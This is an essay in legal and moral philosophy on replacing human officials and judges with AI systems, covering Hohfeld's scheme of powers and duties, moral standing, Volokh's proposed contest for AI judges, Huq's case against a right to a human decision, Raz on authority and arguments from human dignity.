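# Role or moral standing: what matters when an AI takes over a human's place in a decision chain

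## What a post consists of and what moral standing means

Public agencies, courts, hospitals and companies increasingly let AI systems make decisions about people that officials and employees used to make. Such decisions usually involve several steps. One person proposes, another decides, someone higher up approves, and a tribunal may review the result. This sequence is a decision chain, and each place in it is a post, with powers and duties that stay the same whoever fills it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what happens when an AI takes over a post. Some think that only the quality of the decisions matters. Others think that people lose something even if every decision is right, but they disagree about what is lost. It might be someone who can answer for the decision, or the respect of a fellow human being. The dispute involves four questions that are easy to confuse: whether the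 AI performs well, whether it is a moral agent, whether it counts morally in its own right, and what others owe to the people it decides about.

A caseworker in a national benefits agency receives a disability claim from a man who has stopped work because of a damaged back. She can grant the claim, refuse it, or refer it to a senior officer, and she can require him to attend a medical assessment before she decides. She is the decider, meaning whoever or whatever holds the post and makes its decisions. He is the subject, the person the decision is about.

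Now the agency replaces her with an AI system. It reads the same files, chooses among the same three outcomes and sends letters in the same format. Suppose that it gets claims right exactly as often as she did, and makes the same sorts of mistake, so that nobody can object to the change on grounds of accuracy. What did she have that the AI may lack? At least the following:

- the power to grant, refuse or refer a claim, and to order an assessment;
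- a duty to give the claimant reasons;
- exposure to blame, and in the end to dismissal, if she did the job badly;
- the courtesy that claimants and colleagues owed her as the officer in charge of the case;
- her own claims as a person, such as a claim that nobody threaten her at her desk.

The example is invented, but the law that would allow it is decades old. Under section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998*, an officer may make a benefits decision on the Secretary of State's behalf, and so may "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". A writer in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reads the section as presuming that humans are responsible for the machines, and points out that Parliament passed it long before large language models existed. Australia has a similar provision, listed in Services Australia's guide to social security law, that lets the Secretary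 arrange for computer programs to make decisions.

### Powers, duties, claims and liabilities

The items on the caseworker's list are of different kinds, and the usual way to sort them comes from *Hohfeld on Rights*, by the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1919). He complained that lawyers used "right" to mean several different things and reasoned badly as a result. He arranged legal relations in pairs, so that whatever one party holds, another holds its counterpart.

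A claim corresponds to a duty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, an employee with a contract has a claim to her wages, which just means that her employer has a duty to her to pay them.

A power pairs with a liability. When a ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck (another of the encyclopedia's examples), the midshipman acquires a duty to do so. The captain's power is her ability to impose that duty, and the midshipman's liability is his being open to having it imposed. Liability in this sense has nothing to do with blame. Hohfeld's illustration is a Virginia statute that made certain men "liable to serve as jurors". These men had no duty to sit on a jury until the parties to a case and the court's officers took the steps needed to impose one.

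Philosophers call this kind of ability a normative power, which lets its holder change what people may or must do by deciding to change it. In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams describes authority as a normative power over someone else's position. He illustrates this with an employee who is wanted at a meeting. A coworker who asks her to come gives her a reason that she can weigh against the rest of her work, whereas a boss who orders her to come settles the matter, at least as far as her job goes.

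The caseworker's decisions are like the boss's order. If she grants the application, the man with the bad back acquires a claim to a monthly payment and the agency acquires a duty to pay it. If she orders an assessment, he acquires a duty to attend. He has a power too. Hohfeld observed that a traveller who applies at an inn and offers the price puts the innkeeper under a duty to take him in. Similarly, an applicant for benefits puts the agency under a duty to decide when he files his form.

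Powers can be separated from duties. Hohfeld imagines a landowner who has promised one person not to sell to another. He still has the power to sell, and if he sells, he transfers the land and breaks his promise. Similarly, a caseworker who grants a claim against her instructions may make a valid award while breaching a duty. So an AI could, at least on paper, receive all the caseworker's powers without owing anyone a duty.

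Hohfeld developed this scheme for law. Llorca Albareda, García and Lara (2024), in *The Moral Status of AI Entities*, note that some ethicists also apply it to moral rights, since nothing in it is specific to legal rights.

### What the AI takes over

The caseworker's powers go to whoever is appointed to her post. She gained them when the agency gave her the post and lost them when she left, much as a captain loses her command when an admiral relieves her.

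Hohfeld defined a power by facts "under the volitional control of one or more human beings". Taken literally, this means an AI cannot hold one. Its output would either resemble the expiry of a deadline, which changes people's legal positions without anyone deciding anything, or be the means by which an official exercises her own power. But Hohfeld offered the definition only as an approximation, and he presumably did not have computers in mind. He also thought the powers of public officers were comparable to those of agents, people who act on someone else's behalf. That fits the British statute fairly well, because the decisions there belong to the Secretary of State, and officers and computers are two ways of making them. The claimant receives the same payment on any of these descriptions, but whom he should complain to may depend on which one applies.

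Courtesy also seems to pass to whoever or whatever is appointed to a post, if what claimants owed the caseworker was really due to her office. They owed it to her predecessor and would have owed it to a human successor. (Philosophers call this the dignity of office, as distinct from human dignity, which everyone has and nobody can lose.) *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the general idea, arguing that the right way to interact with an AI depends partly on the social role it fills, as well as on what the AI is like in itself. The paper describes a chatbot that declines to discuss a user's loneliness. The refusal seems inappropriate if the chatbot is a mental health screener, but may be a sensible limit if it is a maths tutor. This example shows that a role can set standards for how a machine behaves towards people,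 but not that people owe the machine courtesy in return.

The duty to give reasons is harder to classify. The AI can produce the letter, but Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that this is not enough, because giving a reason is an action for which the speaker takes responsibility. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire. The child does not grasp what follows from the words, such as that one should grab a favourite toy and leave, and so cannot really mean them. If Sparrow and Flenady are right, the AI's letter can justify the refusal only if a person accepts responsibility for its contents, and the duty to give reasons might then pass only to a moral agent. Their argument depends on Brandom's account of assertion. Someone who thinks a reason is simply a true and relevant consideration,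 whoever or whatever states it, can hold that the AI fulfils the duty.

Exposure to blame and dismissal raises a similar doubt. The agency can switch the AI off and call that a dismissal, but Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, think this doesn't serve the purpose that the threat of dismissal served. The sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant sets her private convictions aside and carries out an order as though she agreed with it. Institutions can hold people to this because people have a lasting aversion to losing rank, pay and liberty. Engineers can build an AI system that responds to incentives, but they or its operators can remove the response just as easily. If Schmitz and Bryson are right, the post relied on an aversion to loss that the caseworker brought to it.

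Her claims as a person did not come from the post. She had a claim against being threatened before she joined the agency, and she still has it. Her wages are a mixed case, because she had a claim to them only through the job, but that claim does not pass to the AI. If the agency leases the system, the fee goes to the supplier. Civil servants may also be protected from dismissal by an incoming government, which is an example of what Hohfeld called an immunity, or protection from someone else's power. A legislature could protect an AI system from ministers in the same way, though presumably for the claimants' sake.

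### Moral standing, moral agency and legal personhood

A being has moral standing (many writers say "moral status") if it matters morally for its own sake. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that there are reasons, for that being's sake, to treat it in some ways and not in others, and that anyone who ignores them wrongs it. Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might make them cruel to one another, but that reason is for people's sake, so it gives the animals no standing. Likewise, an agency might forbid its staff to shout at the AI because shouting coarsens them. That could be a good rule, but it wouldn't give the AI moral standing.

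"Standing" has another use that causes confusion. Adams writes of the standing to demand deference, which a traffic officer has but a passer-by who orders a smoker to stop does not. Unlike moral standing, this kind of standing can come with a job.

A moral agent is a being that can grasp moral reasons and that others can rightly praise or blame for what it does. It is usually contrasted with a moral patient, which is another name for a being with moral standing. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey, describes agents as having responsibilities and patients as having rights because harm to them matters. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats it as part of the outward form of dealings between parties, and moral agency as a matter of the parties' inner motivation.

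A healthy adult like the caseworker has all three. Other cases pull them apart.

Most people hold that an infant has full moral standing, but nobody thinks it is a moral agent. An infant is also a legal person, since it can inherit a house. Full moral standing doesn't give someone authority, even over their own affairs. A seven-year-old has full standing, and adults may still overrule her for her own good. So moral standing alone did not qualify the caseworker for her post.

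A company can own the building where the caseworker worked and sue over the lease. Few people think that anyone can wrong the company itself, rather than the people involved in it, and philosophers dispute whether it is a moral agent. Lawmakers could similarly give robots legal status without settling anything about their inner lives. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the European Parliament has considered doing so to deal with civil liability, though not criminal liability.

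The AI in the caseworker's post decides well but may be neither a moral agent nor a moral patient. Sparrow and Flenady report a near consensus that machines are not moral agents. Opinion on their moral standing is more divided. *Artificial Persons* (2026) says that most of the debate is about sentience, the capacity for experience. It argues that an AI without sentience could in principle still be a person, in a sense taken from John Rawls, if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) covers several other positions. Moosavi argues that machine learning brings AI no closer to having a good of its own, while Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that AI systems may already deserve consideration, given the harm a mistake could do. Gunkel would start from relations between people and machines rather than look for the right inner property.

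Examples of a moral agent with no moral standing are hard to find. Floridi and Sanders proposed in 2004 that software could have a "mind-less morality" and be accountable for its actions without being responsible for them, with penalties that include modifying or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this is ordinary cybersecurity, and that one might as well say that swatting a fly holds it responsible. Their own position leaves a small gap between agency and standing, because they argue that a bureaucracy needs officials who respond to penalties but does not need them to be moral patients as such. But human beings respond to penalties partly because they can suffer, and the capacity to suffer is also a common ground for moral standing. An official might in theory respond to penalties without having moral standing, though every official known so far has had both.

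### Four meanings of "moral standing matters"

Suppose the claimant objects to the AI caseworker on the ground that moral standing matters. He could mean any of four things.

1. *The decider must be a moral agent.* If so, an AI may hold the post only once it can grasp moral reasons and answer for its decisions, and until then a human being must hold the post or take responsibility for what the AI does.
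2. *The decider must count morally.* If so, an AI with moral standing might be eligible where an equally accurate one without it is not, although the infant shows that standing could never be the only qualification.
3. *The decider must be the subject's equal.* If so, even an AI that was a moral agent, and a wiser and kinder one than any human official, might be the wrong thing to place over people.
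4. *The decider must show respect for the subject's standing.* If so, the standing in question is the claimant's own, and the AI is unfit for the post if it cannot give him that respect.

Someone who rejects all four will probably judge the AI on its performance alone.

Published arguments tend to combine them. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, holds that in at least some high-stakes cases people have a right to a human decision, one that a human makes or reviews, even where an AI would reach the same conclusion as a human expert. Her main reason is that the subject of the decision deserves recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for giving someone's standing as a person its due weight in deciding how to treat them. She thinks that only a moral agent can give this respect, and that it involves taking the other person seriously "as a moral equal", with vulnerabilities that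 both share. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, similarly argue that respect between persons depends on each recognising the other's moral authority, and that chatbots lack the capacities for this. If this is right, anyone who demands respect from a decision-maker must also demand moral agency. One could object that a careful and fair procedure shows respect for claimants whether a human or an AI runs it.

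To separate the meanings of moral standing, suppose the agency brings the caseworker back, but the AI still reads the files and chooses the outcomes, and she signs each letter without opening the file. The person in the post is now a moral agent who counts morally and is the claimant's equal. Susienka would still deny that the claimant has received the respect due to him, because someone who merely reports an AI's output has not taken on the decision as her own.

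## The argument that only performance matters

A caseworker who signs letters without reading them does not make the decisions more accurate. An agency that cared only about getting claims right would give her other work, and many people would agree with that. They would say that a man with a damaged back needs the right answer about his benefit, and that it makes no difference to him what produced it. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) defends this view for judges, the role where it seems least plausible.

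### An opinion-writing contest

Volokh assumes that someone will one day build a program that writes legal arguments as well as a lawyer does. Researchers have since tested language models as judges, but his argument is about what would follow if one did well. He imagines AI being given more responsibility in stages. Courts would first use it to interpret for witnesses who do not speak English. Clients would then use it to write briefs, and judges would later use it as a staff attorney, the lawyer who drafts opinions for a judge to edit and sign. The program would write a separate opinion for each possible outcome, estimate which is the most persuasive, and recommend that one. If judges find that they almost never need to change its drafts, Volokh thinks they may as well let it decide. Similarly, when a law firm makes an associate a partner, it stops checking every brief and relies on one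 overall judgment of the person's work.

The program has to earn these promotions in a contest, which Volokh names after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average performers do the same ten tasks. Ten experts mark the results without knowing which are the program's, and the program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It need not beat the best, because the railway could never have hired a whole team of workers as good as John Henry. What counts as average depends on the post, so a program considered for the Supreme Court would have to match the experienced appellate judges whom a president might otherwise appoint.

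For a judge's post, the experts might be retired judges, who mark each opinion by whether it persuades them. Volokh uses persuasion as the test, even though people want correct results from a court, because there is no agreed list of correct results to mark against. Lawyers disagree about what makes a ruling correct, and the same lawyer may find two opposite rulings defensible. But if an opinion persuades a panel member, she now believes its result is correct by whatever standard she uses, so it would be odd for her to say that its author is bad at judging.

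For findings of fact, by contrast, the organisers can pick cases in which they know who is lying, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later, and count how often each contestant finds the truth. Many of a benefits caseworker's mistakes would be mistakes of fact.

Volokh thinks that what happens inside the machine is irrelevant. He imagines two AI judges. Judge Hal applies legal rules that its programmers gave it, while Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and screens them against the precedents, which hardly looks like following rules. If a panel finds Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh would appoint Robby. He applies the same reasoning to other qualities that people look for in a judge. He values an oath of office because it makes fair rulings more likely, so a program that has passed tests of fairness doesn't need one. A machine may be incapable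 of compassion, but the panel can still decide which rulings are most compassionate, and those might be the machine's. An AI judge must offer reasons that support its decision, but it need not report how it reached the decision, which Volokh doubts that human judges can reliably do either.

He concedes that the United States would have to amend its constitution to allow AI judges, and that hackers would have more to gain from an AI judge than from a human one, since a single program might decide every case in a jurisdiction. He also concedes that the public's refusal to accept AI judges, even if irrational, may be reason enough not to have them. But in his view, none of this gives a losing party grounds to complain that a machine decided her case.

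The contest may reward the program's skill as an advocate, because the program can write a persuasive opinion for either side and the panel reads only the one for the side the program chose. Volokh expects retired judges not to be swayed by this skill, since they have spent decades resisting advocates. One could also show the panel the best opinion for each side. Even then, the contest would measure agreement with experts. Where the experts share a mistake, a program that makes the same mistake will do best, and Volokh admits this about predictions of how a new legal rule will work out.

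### Looking for a right to a human decision

Some laws already give people a right to a human decision in certain cases. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq found no general justification for such a right. He was writing about governments that use machine learning to sort large numbers of people, for example to award benefits or decide who gets bail. He pointed out that people design all these systems and choose their data, so a right to some human involvement would be satisfied automatically. The right must therefore mean that a human looks at the case after the machine has dealt with it.

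Huq thinks that accuracy, the obvious reason to keep a human decider, usually favours the machine. He cites Richard Berk and colleagues, who studied arraignments for domestic violence and estimated that machine forecasts could halve the rate of repeat offending among those released, from 20 to 10 per cent. Huq takes seriously the concern that errors may fall more heavily on one race or sex than another, but a human decider can distribute errors just as unfairly while making more of them.

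One objection is that people may have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves, even if it doesn't change the result. Huq replies that appearing before a hurried official who dislikes you may be more humiliating than an impersonal process, and he suspects that the wish for a human at this stage is close to an "aesthetic preference". A person who hopes that a human will show mercy has no better claim to a human decision-maker, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

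A more practical argument is that people have information about their own cases that the machine lacks. Huq gives the example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. On this argument, everyone should have such an official.

Huq thinks the example misleads because it leaves out the cases in which the official makes things worse. Guay and Parent found that when probation officers overrode a statistical assessment of risk, the overrides made the assessments less accurate. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Limiting review to people who lose and then appeal doesn't solve the problem, because people whom the machine rightly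 refused (Huq calls them Elizabeth Taylors) will appeal as well as the Catherine Taylors, and money and education may predict who appeals better than the merits do. Huq would rather spend the effort on correcting the data for everyone.

This evidence is strong for forecasts, such as whether somebody will reoffend, where the official trusts her hunch over a statistical estimate. It is weaker for Taylor's problem, an incorrect record. An official who checks whether the file describes the right woman is not making a forecast, and there is less reason to expect her to add errors.

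Huq next challenges two claims about how the state should behave. The first is that the state must act on reasons. He observes that it often gives none, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a machine's designers have reasons, which they build in beforehand. The second is that the state should treat people as individuals and not as members of a statistical group. Huq thinks this claim is partly right. If a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time, its owner can guess while away that the screen is blue, but a friend who walks past and sees it has evidence that depends on what the screen actually shows. Evidence of the friend's kind matters when a court blames someone for a past act, because penalties deter only if they depend on what people did. But governments mostly use machine learning to predict, and Huq sees no similar objection to that use.

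Finally, cheap machine decisions may affect society at large by encouraging governments to do more of what they should do rarely, such as killing by drone, and by concentrating power in whoever holds the data. Huq shares some of these worries but doubts that individuals acting separately could do much about them, even with a right to ask for a human decision-maker.

Huq tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The system must not rely on flawed data, must meet ordinary industry standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. Taylor's complaint would then be that a defective system had classified her, and the remedy would be to repair the system. Huq leaves much of the detail for later work.

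Huq would keep machines out of decisions that have too little past data, nothing measurable to predict, or an ethical component. Volokh would let machines make even ethical decisions if the panel approved of the results. Huq based the exclusion on what machines could do in 2020. Language models now write ethical arguments on request, so anyone who wants to keep the exclusion needs a better reason than that machines are incapable.

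### Authority as a service

A good decision is not necessarily binding. Adams's passer-by may be right about the cigarette without having any authority over the smoker. So even if a machine passes Volokh's contest, we still need a reason why anyone should have to do what it decides.

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that authorities serve people by helping them act on reasons they already have. A directive binds someone if she will conform better to those reasons by following it than by working things out for herself. A hiker, for instance, has reason to avoid slopes with unstable snow. If a warden who knows more about snow than she does closes a path, she does better to obey. She should also let the closure replace her own assessment. If she merely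 weighs it against her own guesses, she will sometimes overrule the warden and lose the benefit of his knowledge.

If a system that reads sensors in the snow replaced the warden and closed paths more reliably than he did, the hiker would have at least as much reason to obey it. Raz's main condition concerns what following the directive does for her, not what issued it. So it seems that a machine can have authority, and that a better machine can have more of it. This is the closest view in the philosophy of authority to Volokh's view of judges.

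Raz's account does limit authority. Some matters, such as whom to marry, are more important to decide for oneself than to decide well, which rules out any matchmaker with the power to command, human or machine. People must also be able to find out that an authority meets the conditions, so a reliable machine that nobody could check would not qualify. The limit most relevant to machines comes from Raz's earlier work, where he held that a directive can be authoritative only if it is, or is at least presented as, somebody's view of how people should behave. A sensor system may have no views, but the agency that runs it can adopt its output as the agency's own, much as British law lets a computer make decisions that belong to the Secretary of State. The agency then holds the authority and exercises it through the machine.

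The account also fits some of a caseworker's powers better than others. When she orders a claimant to attend a medical assessment, one can say that he has reason to get his claim settled properly and that the order helps him do so. But when she refuses his claim, she settles what the agency owes him and does not guide his conduct. One could say that the refusal guides the officials who make payments, and that they do better by following it, but this explains only why the officials should accept the decision, not why the claimant should.

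Raz himself grants that his account may well appear "too thin". Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that it cannot explain the authority of democratic decisions, which does not depend entirely on how sound the results are. If he is right, a machine that wrote better laws than a parliament would still lack something the parliament had. The objection has less force against an AI caseworker, because a legislature can vote to give a human caseworker's powers to a machine, which would then have whatever democratic backing the human had.

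### How many errors is a human decision worth?

Suppose, then, that having a machine decide your claim does wrong you in some way. A defender of performance can accept this and ask how much it matters. The following figures are invented. An agency decides 10,000 claims a year. Its caseworkers get 8 per cent of them wrong, which is 800 errors, and an AI system would get 5 per cent wrong, which is 500. Let *w* be the badness of having a machine decide one claim, measured in errors, so that *w* = 1 would mean that it is as bad as getting the claim wrong. The two options then cost:

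- human caseworkers: 800
- the AI: 500 + 10,000 × *w*

The caseworkers are preferable only if 10,000 × *w* is more than 300, so *w* must exceed 0.03. Someone who prefers them must therefore think that about 33 machine decisions are together at least as bad as one wrong result. If a wrong result means losing the income you live on, 3 per cent of that harm is more than a mild irritation, so this condition is more demanding than it may seem.

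The sum treats all errors alike, but Volokh himself notes, when discussing interpreters, that one should weight mistakes by how serious they are. This can change the answer. Suppose the caseworkers' 800 errors are 300 wrongful refusals and 500 wrongful awards, while the AI's 500 are 400 wrongful refusals and 100 wrongful awards. If a wrongful award is a quarter as bad as a wrongful refusal, the weighted total is 425 for both, so any *w* above zero favours the caseworkers.

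Another option is human review, which Huq criticises. If a reviewer checks all the AI's decisions, she might correct 200 of its 500 errors but also overturn 3 per cent of its 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 285 errors. With all errors again counted equally, the total rises from 500 to 585. Huq would call that a reason not to have her. But 585 is still well below 800, and if her review removes the wrong of having a machine decide, it is worth having once *w* exceeds 0.0085. However, a reviewer who mostly agrees with the machine may not remove that wrong.

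Most people who believe in a right to a human decision would refuse to give a value for *w*. One reason is that the sum lets benefits to some people offset a wrong to others. A claimant who has been wronged is not compensated when a stranger gets the right payment. Ronald Dworkin made this point by calling rights trumps, since a right protects nobody if it gives way whenever the total comes out against it. Suppose the agency could reduce its errors from 8 to 5 per cent by secretly reading claimants' private letters. Most people would object without first weighing the loss of privacy against the reduction in errors.

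Volokh accepts that his way of choosing judges is a form of utilitarianism, but replies that it doesn't favour utilitarian rulings, because a panel of Kantians could run the contest and pick the judge whose rulings they thought morally right. This works for the content of the rulings, but it doesn't help Kantians who think a machine should not be making the ruling at all, because the contest hides from them which opinions a machine wrote.

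A better reply is that the extra 300 people have claims as well. If the agency keeps its caseworkers out of respect for claimants, some claimants will lose their benefit as a result, and they may not feel respected. Defenders of the right could answer that an honest mistake by a fair procedure is bad luck and wrongs nobody. Even Huq partly agrees, arguing that an error is not in itself a moral wrong, since courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt knowing that they will sometimes convict the innocent. But it is harder to call an error bad luck if the agency chose not to use a more accurate system that was available. Many defenders of rights would also accept the AI if the gap in accuracy were large enough, say if caseworkers got 40 per cent of claims wrong and the AI got 1 per cent wrong. They are then also committed to some threshold, though one much higher than 0.03.

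### Rulings that rest on predictions

The dispute so far has been about which considerations to weigh against the quality of an AI's decisions. In 2024, Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi argued in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that an AI judge's rulings would not be good decisions at all, even if they matched a human judge's word for word.

Afrouzi imagines two creatures. The Martian, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, knows where every particle is and can calculate what marks a court's printer will make. The syntax monster has studied the patterns in existing texts and can calculate what a judge would write next. Each lives in a universe so regular that its method never fails. Each becomes a judge and rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom wants to know why. The Martian can only tell him that, given how the particles were arranged, a human judge's printer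 would have produced this ruling. The monster can only cite patterns of letters. Afrouzi thinks Tom could leave with a chuckle and keep his money. A human judge might give poor reasons, but would at least be trying to justify making him pay.

The objection applies only to some uses of prediction. If the monster replaced an economist who forecasts markets, nothing would be lost, because those forecasts already rest on correlations. Afrouzi also does not object to breathalysers, which supply a fact to which the law is then applied.

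Volokh would answer that the opinion does contain good reasons. Afrouzi replies that those reasons had nothing to do with how the machine arrived at the ruling. This matters most in hard cases, where the law leaves several defensible outcomes open. Part of what makes the chosen outcome right in such a case is that it was reached by a defensible procedure. He argues that deciding by reasons is such a procedure and deciding by correlations is not, however good a justification someone adds afterwards.

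But human judges may not decide by the reasons they give. Afrouzi says that this would discredit human courts without strengthening the case for machines. He also thinks that people really do reason consciously about what is justified, and that a description of their brain processes doesn't replace this. He is less sure about juries, which give no reasons for their verdicts, and accepts that he may have to restrict his argument to trials without them. He answers the complaint that courts are slow and expensive by saying that governments choose to underfund them. He admits that it is still hard to say how much a ruling with a proper rationale is worth, which brings back something like *w*.

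The argument depends on Afrouzi's claim that AI, present and future, only predicts from correlations, so a machine that seems to decide a case is really predicting which outcome people will regard as correct. That fairly describes a system trained to copy human labels, such as the content moderation software he discusses. It is less clearly true of systems that developers reward for correct answers in mathematics or programming, regardless of what a human would have written. One can still deny that such a system acts on reasons, but this requires an account of what acting on reasons involves. In his answer about human judges, Afrouzi appeals to conscious reasoning. Yet he also says that his argument would hold even if machines were conscious, and he does not make clear why a conscious machine could not reason at the same level as a person.

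Some theories of judging would make his objection less troubling. Textualists hold that judges should apply the words of a statute as written, and many of them value this because it makes the law predictable. Volokh mentions a remark by the judge Richard Posner that such legalists ought to be enthusiastic about AI, which Posner meant mainly as a criticism of them. In 2026, Jack Kieffaber argued in earnest that if textualists want predictability, they should welcome a machine that can tell people in advance how it will rule, and that those who recoil from it must care about something other than the text. A textualist could reply that she cares about who settles the meaning of a statute. When the words are ambiguous, someone has to choose a reading, and she may not want the company that trained the model to choose it.

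### Explanations, and uncertainty about what is better

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, criticizes both sides. She starts from normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do rather than about the facts. Even if a self-driving car could calculate exactly whom it would injure by swerving, its designers might still not know whether it should swerve.

Many opponents of AI judges argue that people are owed an accurate explanation of how a decision was reached, and that complex machines cannot give one. Cox thinks this is no reason to prefer human judges, even honest and competent ones. In an invented example, a judge thinks it slightly more likely than not that the law allows a landlord to evict a family, but she also thinks that wrongly evicting them would be a grave injustice, whereas wrongly letting them stay would be a minor one. She sensibly rules for the family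 and writes an opinion arguing that the law protects them. Her opinion may be a good one, but it does not describe how she decided. She could have admitted her doubts, but as long as judges generally don't, their opinions are not the accurate explanations that critics demand of machines. This also weakens Afrouzi's contrast between machines and human judges, because the family's lawyer is reading reasons that were not quite the judge's own.

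The same uncertainty is a problem for Volokh and Huq. Those who say that people are entitled only to a better decision, whoever or whatever makes it, assume that somebody knows what "better" means or that, if nobody does, the designers can simply pick a goal and build it in. Cox argues that simply picking a goal is irrational because it ignores how much is at stake if the choice is wrong. A machine with a fixed goal may be unable to take its doubts into account from case to case, as a human judge can, although Cox leaves open whether machines could help with such judgments.

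Her point applies to the break-even sum. Suppose the head of the benefits agency thinks it 60 per cent likely that machine decisions wrong nobody, so that *w* is zero, and 40 per cent likely that *w* is 0.1. She will install the AI if she acts on the view she finds more likely. But if she weights each view by its likelihood, *w* comes to 0.04, which is above the break-even value of 0.03, so she should keep her caseworkers. If she thinks there is even a small chance that claimants have an absolute right to a human decision, she cannot finish the calculation, because she has no number to enter for that view.

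## The argument from dignity

People who believe in an absolute right to a human decision often say that a machine decision offends the claimant's dignity. They mean his human dignity, which he cannot lose, rather than the dignity of an office, which can grow, shrink or end. A judge and a defendant both have human dignity, and the judge keeps hers when she retires. The dignity of her office passes to her successor, at least if the successor is human.

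### Dignity as worth and as rank

The Roman word *dignitas* meant the honour and deference due to rank or high office, and for centuries English speakers used "dignity" in much the same way. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives examples from the law in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2009). When Richard II lost his throne in 1399, a statute recorded that he had given up the "Dignite" of a king. English courts held in 1599 that a chaplain had no dignity, and in 1737 that a man with a doctorate had one.

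The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights uses the word differently, affirming the "inherent dignity" of everyone in the human family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dignity*, the word had no settled meaning of this kind until about 1830 to 1850. The entry cites Christopher McCrudden, who traces both meanings to Rome, since Cicero wrote of "the dignity of the human race". But Debes (2017), in *Dignity*, a history of the idea, denies that the modern notion began with the Roman one.

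Philosophers often take their account of human dignity from Kant, who wrote that whatever has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while whatever is above all price has dignity. Waldron thinks "worth" is a better name for this. People treasure or protect something of great worth, whereas they respect and defer to rank. He hypothesizes that human dignity is still a rank, which modern societies try to give to everybody. He calls this an "upwards equalization of rank", and borrows Gregory Vlastos's picture of a caste society with only one, very high caste.

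In one of his examples, officers stopped the Countess of Rutland's coach in London in 1606 over a debt of a thousand pounds and held her for about a week, until she paid. The Star Chamber ruled that the arrest was unlawful, partly because of her dignity as a peer of the realm. Creditors could then have a commoner locked up for the same debt, but today every debtor has the protection the countess had.

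On this account, dignity depends largely on how officials treat people. Waldron says that applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because it involves "paying attention to a point of view". This is why courts hold hearings, where both sides speak and the tribunal must respond to their arguments in its reasons. Waldron was not writing about AI, and his account could be used to argue for or against letting an AI make such decisions. An AI can read everything a claimant submits and answer each point. Whether that counts as paying attention to the claimant's point of view depends on whether attention requires a mind, or only that what the claimant says can change the result.

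Noblemen also had the right to trial by their peers, so one might argue that if everyone now has noble rank, everyone should be judged by an equal. But Waldron accepts that some noble privileges cannot or should not be extended to everybody, and we can't tell from the history whether this is one of them.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka gives the most direct argument that AI deciders offend human dignity. It has three premises and a conclusion:

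1. Everyone owes other people recognition respect, simply because they are human moral agents.
2. When a decision could change someone's life, respecting them in this way requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of it.
3. An AI cannot bear moral weight.
4. So those who leave such a decision to an AI fail to respect the person it is about, even if the decision is correct.

In 1977 Darwall distinguished recognition respect from appraisal respect. Recognition respect for a person means giving their standing as a person its due weight. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or abilities, which people deserve in different amounts. Few philosophers would dispute that a judge owes recognition respect to a man convicted of fraud, even if she has no esteem for him.

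The second premise is the most original. For Susienka, bearing the weight of a decision means endorsing it as one's own judgment about a particular person, knowing what it will mean for his life. She thinks a person facing life in prison, or an insurer's refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake. A judge should feel the weight of a severe sentence even if it is right, because a decision like that "ought not leave us cold". Her complaint therefore differs from the familiar worry that nobody can be blamed when an AI makes a mistake.

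Susienka supports the third premise by arguing that AI systems have no self-consciousness, emotions or human body, and so do not share the vulnerability that makes compassion possible. She adds that they reason from statistics about large numbers of people, so they would judge her by her zip code or by what her parents did, when she deserves a judgment about her own case.

The point about statistics is weak. Susienka writes that probability gives no information about any individual case, but a patient who hears that an operation kills half the people who have it learns something about his own prospects. Human doctors rely on the same figures. A language model that reads a claimant's file can also respond to details that no other claimant shares. The third premise therefore has to rest on what an AI is, not on the information it uses.

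I would expect more disagreement about the second premise, which goes beyond what Darwall's definition requires.

 

His definition of recognition respect concerns how someone deliberates and doesn't mention feelings. A judge might read every page, treat the defendant's liberty as enormously important, catch an error in the prosecution's case, and feel nothing. She would still seem to have given his standing its due weight. If something is still missing, Susienka needs a separate argument that the judge owed it to the defendant. This doesn't establish that an AI can show recognition respect, because one could say that only a being that understands what a person is can give weight to someone's being a person.

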